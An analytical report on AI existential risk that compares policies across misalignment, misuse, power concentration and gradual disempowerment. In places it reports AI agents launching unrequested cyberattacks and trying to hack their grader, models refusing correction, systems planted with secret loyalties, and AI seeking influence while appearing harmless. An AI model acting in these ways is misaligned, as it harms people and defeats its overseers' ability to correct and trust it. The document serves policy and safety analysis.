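A high total can also favour reducing several risks over eliminating one, because a civilisation that avoids one catastrophe can still suffer another. Suppose misalignment and power concentration are independent and each has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Eliminating misalignment leaves a 10% chance of catastrophe, while cutting both chances by 40%, to 6% each, leaves 11.6%, so eliminating misalignment is better. If each chance is instead 70%, the total is 91%. Eliminating misalignment then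 leaves 70%, while cutting both chances by 40%, to 42% each, leaves about 66%. The broader policy is now better, although the two causes are still equally likely.

The claim that the total probability of catastrophe doesn't affect the ranking of policies is most reliable for people whose totals are around 20% or lower, which includes many of the experts who publish an estimate. It is less reliable for someone like Geoffrey Irving, whose total is about 50%, and it may be badly wrong for someone at 90%.

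Multipliers also work poorly for very small shares. Doubling zero gives zero, so a person who sees no danger of power concentration today would conclude that the national project creates none. But they may see no danger today because no such project exists, in which case the project would add a new risk that no multiplier can represent. A may assign power concentration only 1 point for a similar reason. If the project would raise that to 7 points instead of 2, A's total under the project would be 17.8%. A should still prefer the project to dispersal, but by little more than half the original margin. When possible, it is probably better to estimate the risk under each policy directly and use the multipliers as a check.

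### Risk as a list of scenarios

Engineers made a version of this argument long before anyone talked about p(doom). In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Kaplan and Garrick, who had worked as consultants on hazards such as nuclear reactors, argued that a risk analysis has to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. They listed each scenario in a row of a table, with its description, probability and amount of damage, and defined the risk as the whole table.

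A common formula defines risk as probability times consequence, but this can treat a likely small accident as equal to an unlikely huge one, and Kaplan and Garrick thought the two were clearly different. They preferred to draw a curve showing the probability of at least each level of damage. "A single number is not a big enough concept," they wrote. If the curves for two reactor designs have different shapes, there may be no simple answer to which design is riskier. An analyst can still rank the designs by deciding how bad each level of damage is and taking an average, but Kaplan and Garrick warned that this loses a great deal of information.

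For Kaplan and Garrick, a table also describes what could happen under a particular course of action, such as building the reactor or not building it. They rejected the question of how much risk is acceptable in general, because a sensible person accepts a risk only as part of an option with costs and benefits, and only if no better option is available. By that standard, nobody can accept or refuse A's 20% yet, because it describes a future in which governments do whatever A expects them to do. The useful figures are the 12.8% and the 23.9%.

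A and B's tables leave out an important column, the consequences of each risk. *Total existential risk*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, points out that adding risks together assumes they are equally severe. The entry calls this assumption reasonable for existential catastrophes. It may be reasonable for two ways of going extinct, but it is less obviously so when one catastrophe kills everyone and another leaves billions of people alive under a permanent dictatorship.

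Let w be how bad B thinks a power-concentration catastrophe is relative to the other three kinds. The project then leaves 5.3 + 24w units of expected harm and dispersal leaves 10.3 + 4.8w, which are equal when w is about 0.26. B should therefore prefer dispersal unless B thinks a permanent dictatorship is less than about a quarter as bad as the other catastrophes. Some people do hold views like that, and they could accept all of B's probabilities and still prefer the project, as A does.

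Some critics would never trust such a table, arguing that somebody must have forgotten something. Kaplan and Garrick answered them by adding a row called "other" and giving it a probability. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a current textbook chapter, still teaches this method. The forgotten scenarios don't affect the choice between two policies if both policies change their probability by the same factor, because they then add the same amount to each policy's total. As Kaplan and Garrick noted, every option has an incomplete list, so incompleteness alone can't count against any one option.

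This works less well for AI than for reactors. Kaplan and Garrick estimated the "other" row from the absence of any such accident in all the years reactors had run, but nobody has run smarter-than-human AI for even a year. The row is also large for AI, since respondents to the 2020 survey gave "other" scenarios a median of 20% of the risk. It is hard to say how a policy would change a scenario that nobody has described.

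### Causes that overlap

In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick added that the categories in the table should be mutually exclusive, so that no event appears twice. AI risks don't fit this condition well. Grey and Segerie treat races between developers as an amplifier that makes every category of risk more likely and more severe. If a race leads a company to release an untested system that then takes over, it isn't clear whether misalignment or the race caused the takeover, but using the formula requires placing it in one category.

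In another invented example, someone expects an 8% chance of a catastrophe from misalignment alone, a 6% chance of one from racing alone and a 4% chance of one that involves both, for a total of 18%. A policy's effect depends on what "involves both" means.

The catastrophe may need both causes. In that case, a misaligned system escapes control only because its developer was too rushed to notice the problem, so either better alignment or an end to the race would have prevented it. Alternatively, either cause may be enough on its own. The misaligned system would then have taken over even without a race, and the race would still have caused a catastrophe if the system had been fixed.

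| Policy | Points prevented if the 4% needs both causes | Points prevented if either cause is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Remove misalignment | 12 | 8 |
| Remove racing | 10 | 6 |
| Remove both | 18 | 18 |

If the catastrophes in the 4% need both causes, either policy alone would prevent them, so adding the two policies' separate effects counts them twice and gives 22 points out of a total of 18. If either cause is enough, the separate effects add up to only 14 points, because the last 4 go away only when governments adopt both policies.

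Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem for decades, since most diseases have several causes. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) uses a hypothetical group of 1,000 people exposed to both asbestos and tobacco smoke, of whom 35 develop lung cancer. Smoking alone caused nine of the cases, asbestos alone caused four, the combination caused 21, and one would have occurred anyway. Removing smoking would have prevented 30 cases, and removing asbestos would have prevented 25. Both figures are correct, even though they add up to 55, because removing either exposure would have prevented the 21 cases caused by the combination.

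Experts can easily go wrong when dividing harm among its causes, as Rothman and Greenland (2005) describe in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left over. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, whatever the true figure for work, because a single case can have several causes, so the total of the percentages has no upper limit. An AI expert would make the same mistake by arguing that racing can't account for more than 20% of the danger because misalignment accounts for 80%.

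Rothman and Greenland give the example of chickens, some strains of which develop yellow legs if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn will see yellow legs in only one strain and conclude that the condition is genetic. A farmer who keeps only the susceptible strain and varies the feed will conclude that the condition comes from the diet. Rothman and Greenland say there is no reasonable way to divide the responsibility between genes and corn, because the legs turn yellow only with both.

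Some of the disagreement between AI experts may be of this kind. An engineer who takes competition between companies for granted would attribute a takeover to poor alignment, while a diplomat who takes poor alignment for granted would attribute it to competition. They could expect the same events and still assign very different shares to the two causes. The surveys can't show how common this is, because they included no question about what would have prevented the catastrophe respondents had in mind.

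Causes can also overlap when their shares add up to exactly 100%. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, both exposed to two hazards. Either hazard alone is enough to make the first person ill, while the second falls ill only from the combination. Removing either hazard saves only the second person, so each hazard seems to account for half of the illness, and the shares add up to 100%. The shares would be the same if each person were sensitive to a different hazard and there were no overlap.

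These distinctions can change which policy is most valuable, even when the probability of every scenario stays the same. Suppose the example also includes a 9% chance of a catastrophe from misuse, which doesn't overlap with the other scenarios. If the 4% needs both misalignment and racing, removing misuse is the least valuable of the three policies, because it prevents 9 percentage points of risk while the others prevent 12 and 10. If either cause is enough, removing misuse is the most valuable, because the others prevent only 8 and 6.

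The order of policies also matters. Once governments have dealt with misalignment, ending the race lowers the risk by another 6 percentage points if the 4% needed both causes, and by another 10 if either was enough. A campaigner who hears that the alignment problem is nearly solved should care less about racing than before in the first case and more in the second.

### Shares by what would have prevented the catastrophe

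It is possible to divide a total without any overlap, even when the causes are tangled. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, do it by asking whether a particular event occurs. Some futures reach an existential outcome through a catastrophe on the scale of a whole civilisation. Others reach it without one, for instance through a gradual loss of control. The total is then

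P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(existential outcome if catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without catastrophe).

To take invented numbers, if a catastrophe has a 30% chance of happening and a 50% chance of proving existential if it does, and there is a 5% chance of an existential outcome without a catastrophe, the total chance of an existential outcome is 15 + 5 = 20%. Each future either contains the catastrophe or doesn't, so no future is counted twice. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this holds even though the same causes may operate in both groups, since dependence on AI can weaken a society's defences against a disaster and also slowly erode its control.

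Judging a policy by only one part of the equation can also be misleading. Of the 30 points of catastrophe in the example, 15 are recoverable and 15 aren't. A policy that prevents 10 of the recoverable points and 1 of the others leaves 19 points of catastrophe, of which 14 are existential. The chance that a catastrophe proves existential rises from 50% to about 74%, which looks much worse on its own. But total existential risk falls from 20% to 19%, and recoverable catastrophes also become much less likely.

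Sienicki and Sienicki provide no probabilities of their own, and their division doesn't tell A and B which policy to choose, because it separates futures by whether they contain a catastrophe and not by what would prevent it. A policymaker can use the same method to sort the imagined catastrophes by which measures would have prevented them, instead of by what caused them. For misalignment and racing, there are four groups: catastrophes that only better alignment would have prevented, those that only an end to the race would have prevented, those that either would have prevented, and those that would have required both. The disputed 4% goes into one of the last two groups, and the total is still 18%.

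Medical statisticians have taken similar approaches. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* defines each risk factor's contribution by what would happen to patients if someone intervened on it. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* gives separate weights to different combinations of causes, and those weights add up to 100%, while the percentages for single causes may not. The drawback is that even four causes can occur in 15 combinations, before considering whether every cause in a combination is necessary. Few people could estimate 15 numbers credibly, so most would do better to focus on the one or two overlaps that a proposed policy would affect.

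Assigning each scenario to one main cause, as A and B did, still gives the right answer as long as the multiplier covers all of the policy's effects on the scenarios in that group, including its effects through other causes. For example, suppose 6 of A's 14 points for misalignment are takeovers that happen only because companies are racing. If the national project ends the race completely, it removes those 6 points and leaves 8, so its multiplier for misalignment is about 0.57, even if its engineers learn nothing new about alignment.

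Another analyst could assign the same points as A to all four causes but think misaligned systems will take over however slowly people build them. Ending the race would then prevent none of the 14 points. The multiplier would be 1, and the project would leave a risk of 19.8%, hardly better than doing nothing.

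## Which policies lower one risk and raise another?

The national project and wide dispersal were simplified versions of real proposals. People often disagree about whether the real ones would raise or lower a given risk, and by how much. The multipliers are therefore less certain than in the invented example, but we can usually tell which causes of catastrophe people disagree about.

### Open-weight release

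A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests, cut off a user and fix a fault for everyone at once. It gives up this control when it publishes the model's weights, or trained parameters. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall a published model, and that users can get around its safeguards with a little more training or with prompts that trick it. They also credit open-weight models with enabling breakthrough research and giving many more people access to powerful tools.

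Some of the best recent evidence on misuse concerns hacking. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. A few days before that date, British and American government institutes published the results of a joint test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model was far behind the leading American ones at offensive hacking but beat GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, setting a new high for open weights. Kimi K3 helped to carry out attacks and write exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) without any resistance, so nobody would have to strip out its safeguards, which is what people usually worry about.

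The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had already tested GLM-5.2 and a second open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short tasks that each require one hacking skill and on simulated networks where a model has to plan and complete a whole attack. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) quotes the institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards. The gap between open and closed models seems wider on the simulated networks than on the short tasks, which gives defenders a bit more time than the short tasks alone would suggest. If open models keep following closed ones in this way, open release raises the risk of misuse mainly by shortening the time people have to repair their systems.

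Supporters of open release can reply that a model does little extra harm if criminals can already get something better. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes a test of this on gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. The researchers trained it to be as dangerous as possible, once with web browsing and tasks related to creating biological threats, and once with security puzzles. It still scored below o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. Companies should probably run this test before every open release, but the result doesn't show how dangerous later, stronger models would be. Scoring below a closed model is also only partly reassuring, because the closed model's owner can ban a user who tries to build a weapon with it.

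Developers can also weaken the dangerous ability itself before they publish a model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot says it did this to its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. This should last longer than training a model to refuse, because less of the ability remains for an attacker to unlock, but experience with biology suggests that it won't last forever. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* discusses Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, whose developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. This filtering slows attackers but doesn't stop them, because anyone who can find those sequences in a public database can train the model on them afterwards, and language models now help with the work.

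The main argument for open release is that it limits companies' power over users. A company that sells access to a closed model can raise the price or withdraw the service, but it can't do either to people who run their own copy. The programmer Armin Ronacher argues in his essay *P(doom)* (2026) that without Chinese open-weight models, everyone outside a few American companies, especially Europeans, would be in an awful position.

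*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to think that open release could make some coups easier. Once open models can hack as well as Anthropic's Mythos, a smaller group could disrupt a country's digital systems at a critical moment. That seems right, but plotters who want to stay in power also have to beat opponents who have the same tools, so this danger looks closer to misuse than to lasting power concentration.

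The effects on the other two causes are harder to judge. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model for signs of misalignment, but if they find a serious fault, its developer can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded. Releasing the weights also makes customers less dependent on a handful of suppliers, but those suppliers then face more competition and may be less careful as a result.

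Part of the conflict between misuse and power concentration comes from treating access as all or nothing. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, looks for a middle ground, because the risk of a coup is very high if only one person has a dangerous ability, such as designing weapons, but giving it to everybody includes terrorists. The report recommends sharing such abilities with several trusted groups, such as auditors and legislators from different parties, and making most of the less dangerous ones, such as skill in political strategy, available to the public. This works for a model on a company's servers, but published weights contain all of a general-purpose model's abilities, so a developer can't release its skill in political strategy while withholding its skill in hacking unless methods like Moonshot's work very well.

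### One project or several

A US congressional commission has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and others in the country have made similar proposals. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough note from the AI strategy research group Forethought, considers what would happen if the West had only one developer of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can).

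Forethought expects that ending the race between Western companies would matter less than it first appears, since teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could restrain companies even if they stayed separate. Competition also encourages some caution, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to seem more responsible than their rivals.

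Pooling all the West's computing power in one project could ease or intensify the race with China. The project might build a larger lead, then use part of it for testing before making anything much smarter than people. But China might merge its own developers in response, and an American government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would find it awkward to stop for safety tests at the critical moment.

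A merger's effect on security is also uncertain. One organisation has fewer systems to defend than five, and the government would probably give it the best protection available. But it would also attract more serious attacks, and sooner. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep models away from terrorists than from China, which has far more skill and would have a stronger motive to steal them.

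A merger would almost certainly concentrate power, though Forethought is unsure by how much. Companies with similar technology can expose one another's misconduct, and they have to sell their best systems to stay in business, which spreads the benefits through society. A single project would face no such pressure and would work more closely with the government. Congress could order it to sell access and submit to oversight, but Forethought hasn't seen a plan that would clearly stop the project from ignoring those orders once it became powerful enough.

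Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. It says this could be wrong if AI takeover, or the spread of weapons that could end the world, turned out to be the larger danger. It also says its own p(doom) from misalignment is below 10%, lower than many people's.

A higher figure alone wouldn't be a reason to support the merger, because Forethought also expects the merger to do little to reduce the risk of takeover. On that view, the merger's multiplier for misalignment is close to 1, compared with 0.5 in the invented example. Whether Forethought is right depends on how China would react and whether governments can regulate several companies at once.

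Davidson and colleagues explain why a coup would be easier with a single project. They worry particularly about secret loyalties, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution but actually serves one person. The head of a project that had replaced its human researchers with obedient AI could order them to build such a loyalty into the next generation of systems. That generation would pass it on to its successors, and eventually to military robots. If the project knew much more than anyone else about hiding loyalties, outsiders would struggle to detect it. With several developers of similar strength, one company's systems could monitor another's, and an army could buy from more than one supplier.

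The scenario is a projection, and Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that anyone who tried this with a prominent system of the time would find it very hard to keep secret. They also accept that centralisation could reduce racing and make theft harder. They advise against it unless other risks make it necessary, in which case they recommend that legislators, courts and ideally allied governments oversee the project.

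Forethought thinks choosing a good version of each arrangement matters much more than the number of projects. In one version, the central project would only do the initial training and safety testing, then let private companies adapt and sell models nearly as good as its best ones. This might appeal to someone near the break-even split, though the companies would still depend on the project for every new model.

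### Obedience and refusal

AI developers have to decide whom their models should obey. If a developer discovers that a model has picked up an aim nobody intended, she will want to switch it off, retrain it and test it again. A model that always obeys its developer will let her, but one that acts on its own sense of right and wrong might refuse. If that sense is what went wrong, the refusal would keep her from fixing it. People who worry mostly about misalignment therefore have a reason to prefer obedient models, at least until someone can reliably check a model's aims.

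People who worry about coups see danger in the same obedience. Davidson and colleagues argue that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on rulers throughout history. They want AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone bypass a project's security or plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. They also think military systems should sometimes refuse an order even if the commander insists that it is legal. Today's military systems are all designed to follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for staying within the law.

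It is hard to specify which orders a model should refuse. If models try to follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, the writers gain enormous power, because they may have intentions nobody else can see. If models defer to a committee, the committee could stage a coup. If models interpret the rules for themselves, they may act on a loophole nobody foresaw. Anyone worried about misalignment will probably like this last option least, because it relies most on the model's own judgment. Davidson and colleagues don't settle on any of these options, and mainly recommend testing models and their rules on a huge number of strange cases.

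Refusals can also obstruct safety research. Researchers may need to create models with secret loyalties to learn how to detect them. A model can't easily tell a researcher from a plotter, and if it refuses all such requests, it blocks the researchers too. Davidson and colleagues suggest that models could help only after several people have approved the work, or help by default while the company keeps a record for others to review.

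A model can refuse to help plan a coup and still let its developers retrain it or switch it off, so preventing coups conflicts less with keeping AI correctable than it seems to. Davidson and colleagues propose giving autonomous weapons an off switch that works whatever the system has learned. Some conflict remains, because a plotter with the authority to retrain a model could train the refusals away. The refusals therefore offer lasting protection only if retraining requires several people's consent. Davidson and colleagues also want AI systems to alert independent outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup. A model with poor judgment that did this on a mistaken suspicion would be acting against its developer in the way that people worried about misalignment fear.

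Hardly any measurements support these arguments about designs. The most useful measurement for choosing between obedience and refusal would be how often a model that refuses illegitimate orders also blocks legitimate corrections.

### The pacing debate of autumn 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) calls for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, for two main reasons. The first is that AI now does so much of the work of building the next generation of AI that progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could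 take over the entire internet.

Both reasons, and the benefit he expects, are mainly about misalignment. He thinks if researchers spend an extra year or two on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

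Amodei (2026), the best-known supporter of pacing AI development, thinks too much pacing would lower one risk but raise the risk of concentrated power. In November, he rejected a complete pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Other people support a slowdown for different reasons. *We Should Slow Down*, an August 2026 blog post, backs an earlier petition for pacing because very rapid change could strain already fragile social institutions. Someone could worry about this kind of structural failure even if they believed that every AI system would do exactly what its developers intend.

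Ronacher writes that he agrees with all of Amodei's observations and, to a large degree, with his concerns, yet he feels strongly opposed to the essay because he worries about a different danger. He says he doesn't worry about people using AI to build a nuclear weapon, or about America losing to China. "I almost exclusively worry about what this does to us as humans," he writes, and by "us" he means everyone who isn't working on the closed models. He objects to letting very few American corporations decide who can do what with the technology. In this report's terms, he fears power concentration and the part of structural failure that comes from dependence on AI.

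This explains why Ronacher wants nearly the opposite policy. If the danger is that a few companies control something everyone else needs, an agreement among those companies about how fast to proceed could strengthen their position. He would prefer that regulators had forced the companies to publish their weights.

Ronacher doesn't expect AI to cause human extinction even if nobody slows down, so he and Amodei aren't an example of two people with the same total probability. But his low probability of extinction doesn't fully explain his policy. Someone who thought extinction unlikely and had no other worry might find Amodei's plan unnecessary, but would have little reason to demand open weights.

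Ronacher also disagrees about the cause of the misbehaviour. He points out that the models causing trouble are closed American ones, and he blames the economics of the companies behind them, which sell subscriptions at a loss and seem not to know what all their systems are doing. This plausibly explains how a swarm could go unnoticed, but it is less clear that open weights would help. Ronacher himself says that today's rogue agents are tolerable because people can turn them off once they find them. That would become harder if thousands of unconnected operators ran equally capable agents.

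In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, suggested slowing down, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably. Since Karpf is mostly concerned with who sets the pace, he might well accept a slowdown that a public regulator controlled.

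Amodei has acknowledged this danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which he called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because of their data centres, expertise and influence over huge numbers of users. By November he was proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. This partly addresses Karpf's concern, because the law would bind the companies, but it does much less to address Ronacher's, because the companies would keep their model weights.

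The effect of pacing on misuse depends on who slows down. If the leading companies slow down and open-weight developers don't, the first model with a dangerous new ability will arrive later, but an open-weight equivalent will follow it more quickly. Defenders would then have less time to use the closed model to repair their systems before criminals get an equivalent. An agreement that also covered open-weight developers would avoid this problem, but several of the strongest are Chinese, so it would probably have to wait for Amodei's third step.

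### Measures that may help against several causes

Some measures, such as information security, might appeal to Amodei, Ronacher and Karpf alike because they don't require a choice between these dangers. If thieves can't steal a model, terrorists are less likely to get hold of it. Forethought adds that keeping models away from China would probably reduce the pressure to race, because the United States could be more confident of its lead. Security precautions also make it harder for a misaligned system to copy itself to computers outside the company.

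Security helps against power concentration only if it also restricts the people at the top. Davidson and colleagues consider senior executives the most serious insider threat, because they can demand permissions that nobody else would get. They recommend dividing development between teams, having several people review all the code, and storing a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several safe places so that later checks would reveal tampering. Security that keeps outsiders out but does not restrict the chief executive could make a coup easier. A leader might also cite security as the reason for keeping the best models to himself.

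Outside audits can also address more than one cause. An auditor who looks for hidden aims may find one that developed by accident during training or one that an executive planted. The evaluators Amodei wants would monitor training as well as test the finished model. They could also confirm that a company has kept a promise to slow down, which would make it easier for its rivals to keep theirs. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

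Audits depend on access and independence. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to see a model's internal workings and training data, and ideally the code and its history, but each additional person with that access could leak something. Ronacher complains that METR, the evaluation group Amodei names, has strong ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Those ties may not much bother someone who worries about accidental misalignment, because a friendly auditor who understands the technology could still find an honest mistake, but they matter far more to someone who suspects the executives.

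Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on preparing society for harmful uses of AI that nobody prevents. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and say it must become central. For example, a hospital with offline backups and up-to-date software is better protected against a criminal gang, a hostile government and a runaway swarm of AI agents. Its managers don't need to know which of these is most likely, which helps considerably when experts disagree so much about how much each contributes to the risk.

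Resilience would do the most good if there is time to build it. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but were nothing like a separate species. They and Bommasani now argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, even if its abilities keep improving quickly. If that is right, institutions will have a chance to adapt. People who expect superintelligence to overcome those limits will expect much less from resilience, at least against an AI takeover. A well-defended network might stop a swarm of today's agents, but it probably wouldn't stop a system that finds flaws much faster than people can repair them.

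Pacing and resilience can be compatible. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, though they criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. That time would help both the hospital and alignment researchers.

Even policies that build resilience can create risks. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving powerful hacking tools to the people who protect critical systems before others get them. For a while, a small group would have tools that nobody else could match, and one of its members could exploit flaws instead of repairing them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several parties to monitor the work. With that precaution, early access should make a coup less likely by making military and government computers harder to hijack.

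### The policies compared

In the table, "lower" and "higher" describe the likely effect compared with current practice. "Disputed" means there are serious arguments for and against the effect, and a dash means there is no strong argument for any effect. In the row on refusals, the comparison is with models that simply obey their developer.

| Policy | Misalignment | Misuse | Power concentration | Structural failure |
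|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release | Disputed | Higher | Lower | Disputed |
| A single national or allied project | Disputed | Lower | Higher | Disputed |
| Models that refuse illegitimate orders | Disputed | — | Lower | — |
| Slowing the frontier | Lower | Disputed | Disputed | Lower |
| Information security that also restricts executives | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
| Audits by independent outsiders | Lower | Lower | Lower | Lower |
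| Societal resilience | Disputed | Lower | Lower | Lower |

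## What changes if the catastrophe is gradual?

An off switch might stop an AI system that is trying to seize control within a few weeks. It would be much less useful in a country that had spent 20 years handing its courts, banks and food supply to AI, because switching the AI off would cause a famine. So the best policies depend partly on how fast a catastrophe would unfold.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

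Many writers on existential risk, including Toby Ord, have pictured an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and defends an alternative, the accumulative hypothesis. On this view, a series of smaller disruptions, none of them an existential catastrophe by itself, gradually weakens society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

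Her main illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and messages are so common that people no longer agree on basic facts, and governments of every kind watch their citizens closely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust officials, and countries that might have helped one another are dealing with their own crises. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society less weakened by the earlier problems might have recovered from the same attack.

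Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years. She gives no probability for her scenario, and says only that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one.

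Her scenario is hard to classify by speed because the damage builds up over 15 years but the final collapse is quick. It seems best to count it as gradual, since an emergency team can do little by the time of the collapse, and most of the measures that could have helped would have had to start years earlier.

Paul Christiano told two stories of this kind in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which supplied two of the scenarios in the 2020 survey. In the first, which he calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes it much easier to achieve whatever people can measure. A police force gets fewer reported crimes, partly because its AI systems become good at suppressing complaints and making people feel safe. Companies increase their profits by manipulating their customers. For a while people notice and choose better measures, but eventually the systems become too complicated for anyone to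 correct. People do get richer, so well-informed observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

In the second story, "going out with a bang", some AI systems have learned to seek influence. They behave well at first, because being useful and looking harmless is the best way to gain more influence. Society comes to depend on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many of them failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a cascade of failures, and the systems have no further reason to cooperate.

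The bang is quick, but the dependence that makes it fatal takes years to develop, and Christiano doesn't see a sharp distinction between the early failures in the two stories. The researchers who responded to the 2020 survey regarded slow failure as a substantial part of the risk. On average, they gave 18% of the total risk to the whimper, 16% to the bang and 16% to a fast takeover by a single superintelligent system.

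### How people could lose control without a takeover

In both of Christiano's stories, AI systems pursue something other than what people want. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even if each system did what its designers intended.

The argument starts from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and not only because some officials and managers are kind. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to defend it and enough consent to govern without constant revolt, while a company needs staff and customers. These needs give people some influence even over rulers who don't care about them.

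AI could remove that need. If it does nearly every job better and more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff will lose business to one that doesn't. Armies and ministries will face the same pressure, so people could lose influence even if nobody wants them to.

In the economy, people first lose their wages, and then their say in what gets produced as AI also takes over purchasing and investment decisions. Culture changes because AI produces most of what people read, watch and talk to. In the past, an idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, or at least to make their society poorer and weaker. Once AI does the productive work, a society can adopt ideas that are very bad for people and still prosper by the usual measures. The state gets its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines, so it has less reason to fear its citizens or to please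 them.

Each of these changes makes the others worse. People without an income have less political influence, so the state has less reason to provide one. A culture that AI largely produces may make it seem normal, or even admirable, to hand over more decisions. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral begins with culture, because people's values determine how they vote, their votes shape the rules for the economy, and weak rules speed up the adoption of AI, which changes the culture again. It says that social media algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust in this way, but it cites only one source for this, from 2014.

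The process ends when people can no longer reverse it. Kulveit and his colleagues think the loss of influence would be worldwide and permanent, and could even lead to extinction, because keeping billions of people alive takes land, energy and food that the economy might put to other uses.

Oil-dependent countries offer a partial test of the argument. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on the tokens (chunks of text) that AI models process, compares a future state funded by AI to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their governments get most of their income from oil rather than from their citizens' work. The paper says most people in such countries live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. But Saudis can't vote their rulers out. The comparison therefore gives more support to the prediction that people would lose their political voice than to the prediction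 that they would lose their income.

### Could people still correct course?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, raises several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes from August 2025. The first is that if wages disappear, income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are human. AI could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax the machines' earnings and share out the revenue.

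Defenders of the argument, some of whom co-wrote the paper, reply that property and taxes exist only as long as a state enforces them. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or benefits has no other income if those payments stop. This reply seems strong for most people, because their survival would depend on a state that had just lost its main reason to care about them. It is weaker for the very rich, who would still have a lot of influence over the state.

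Davidson also doubts that the people in charge would let themselves lose control. If researchers have solved alignment, presidents and chief executives can ask a truthful AI adviser where events are heading, and it will warn them. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders should be able to agree on a way to stop. One answer is that leaders often ignore excellent advice, including advice from climate scientists. Another is that the parties must settle who gives up what to reach an agreement, and each may prefer to stay rich and powerful for a century, even if AI controls the future after that.

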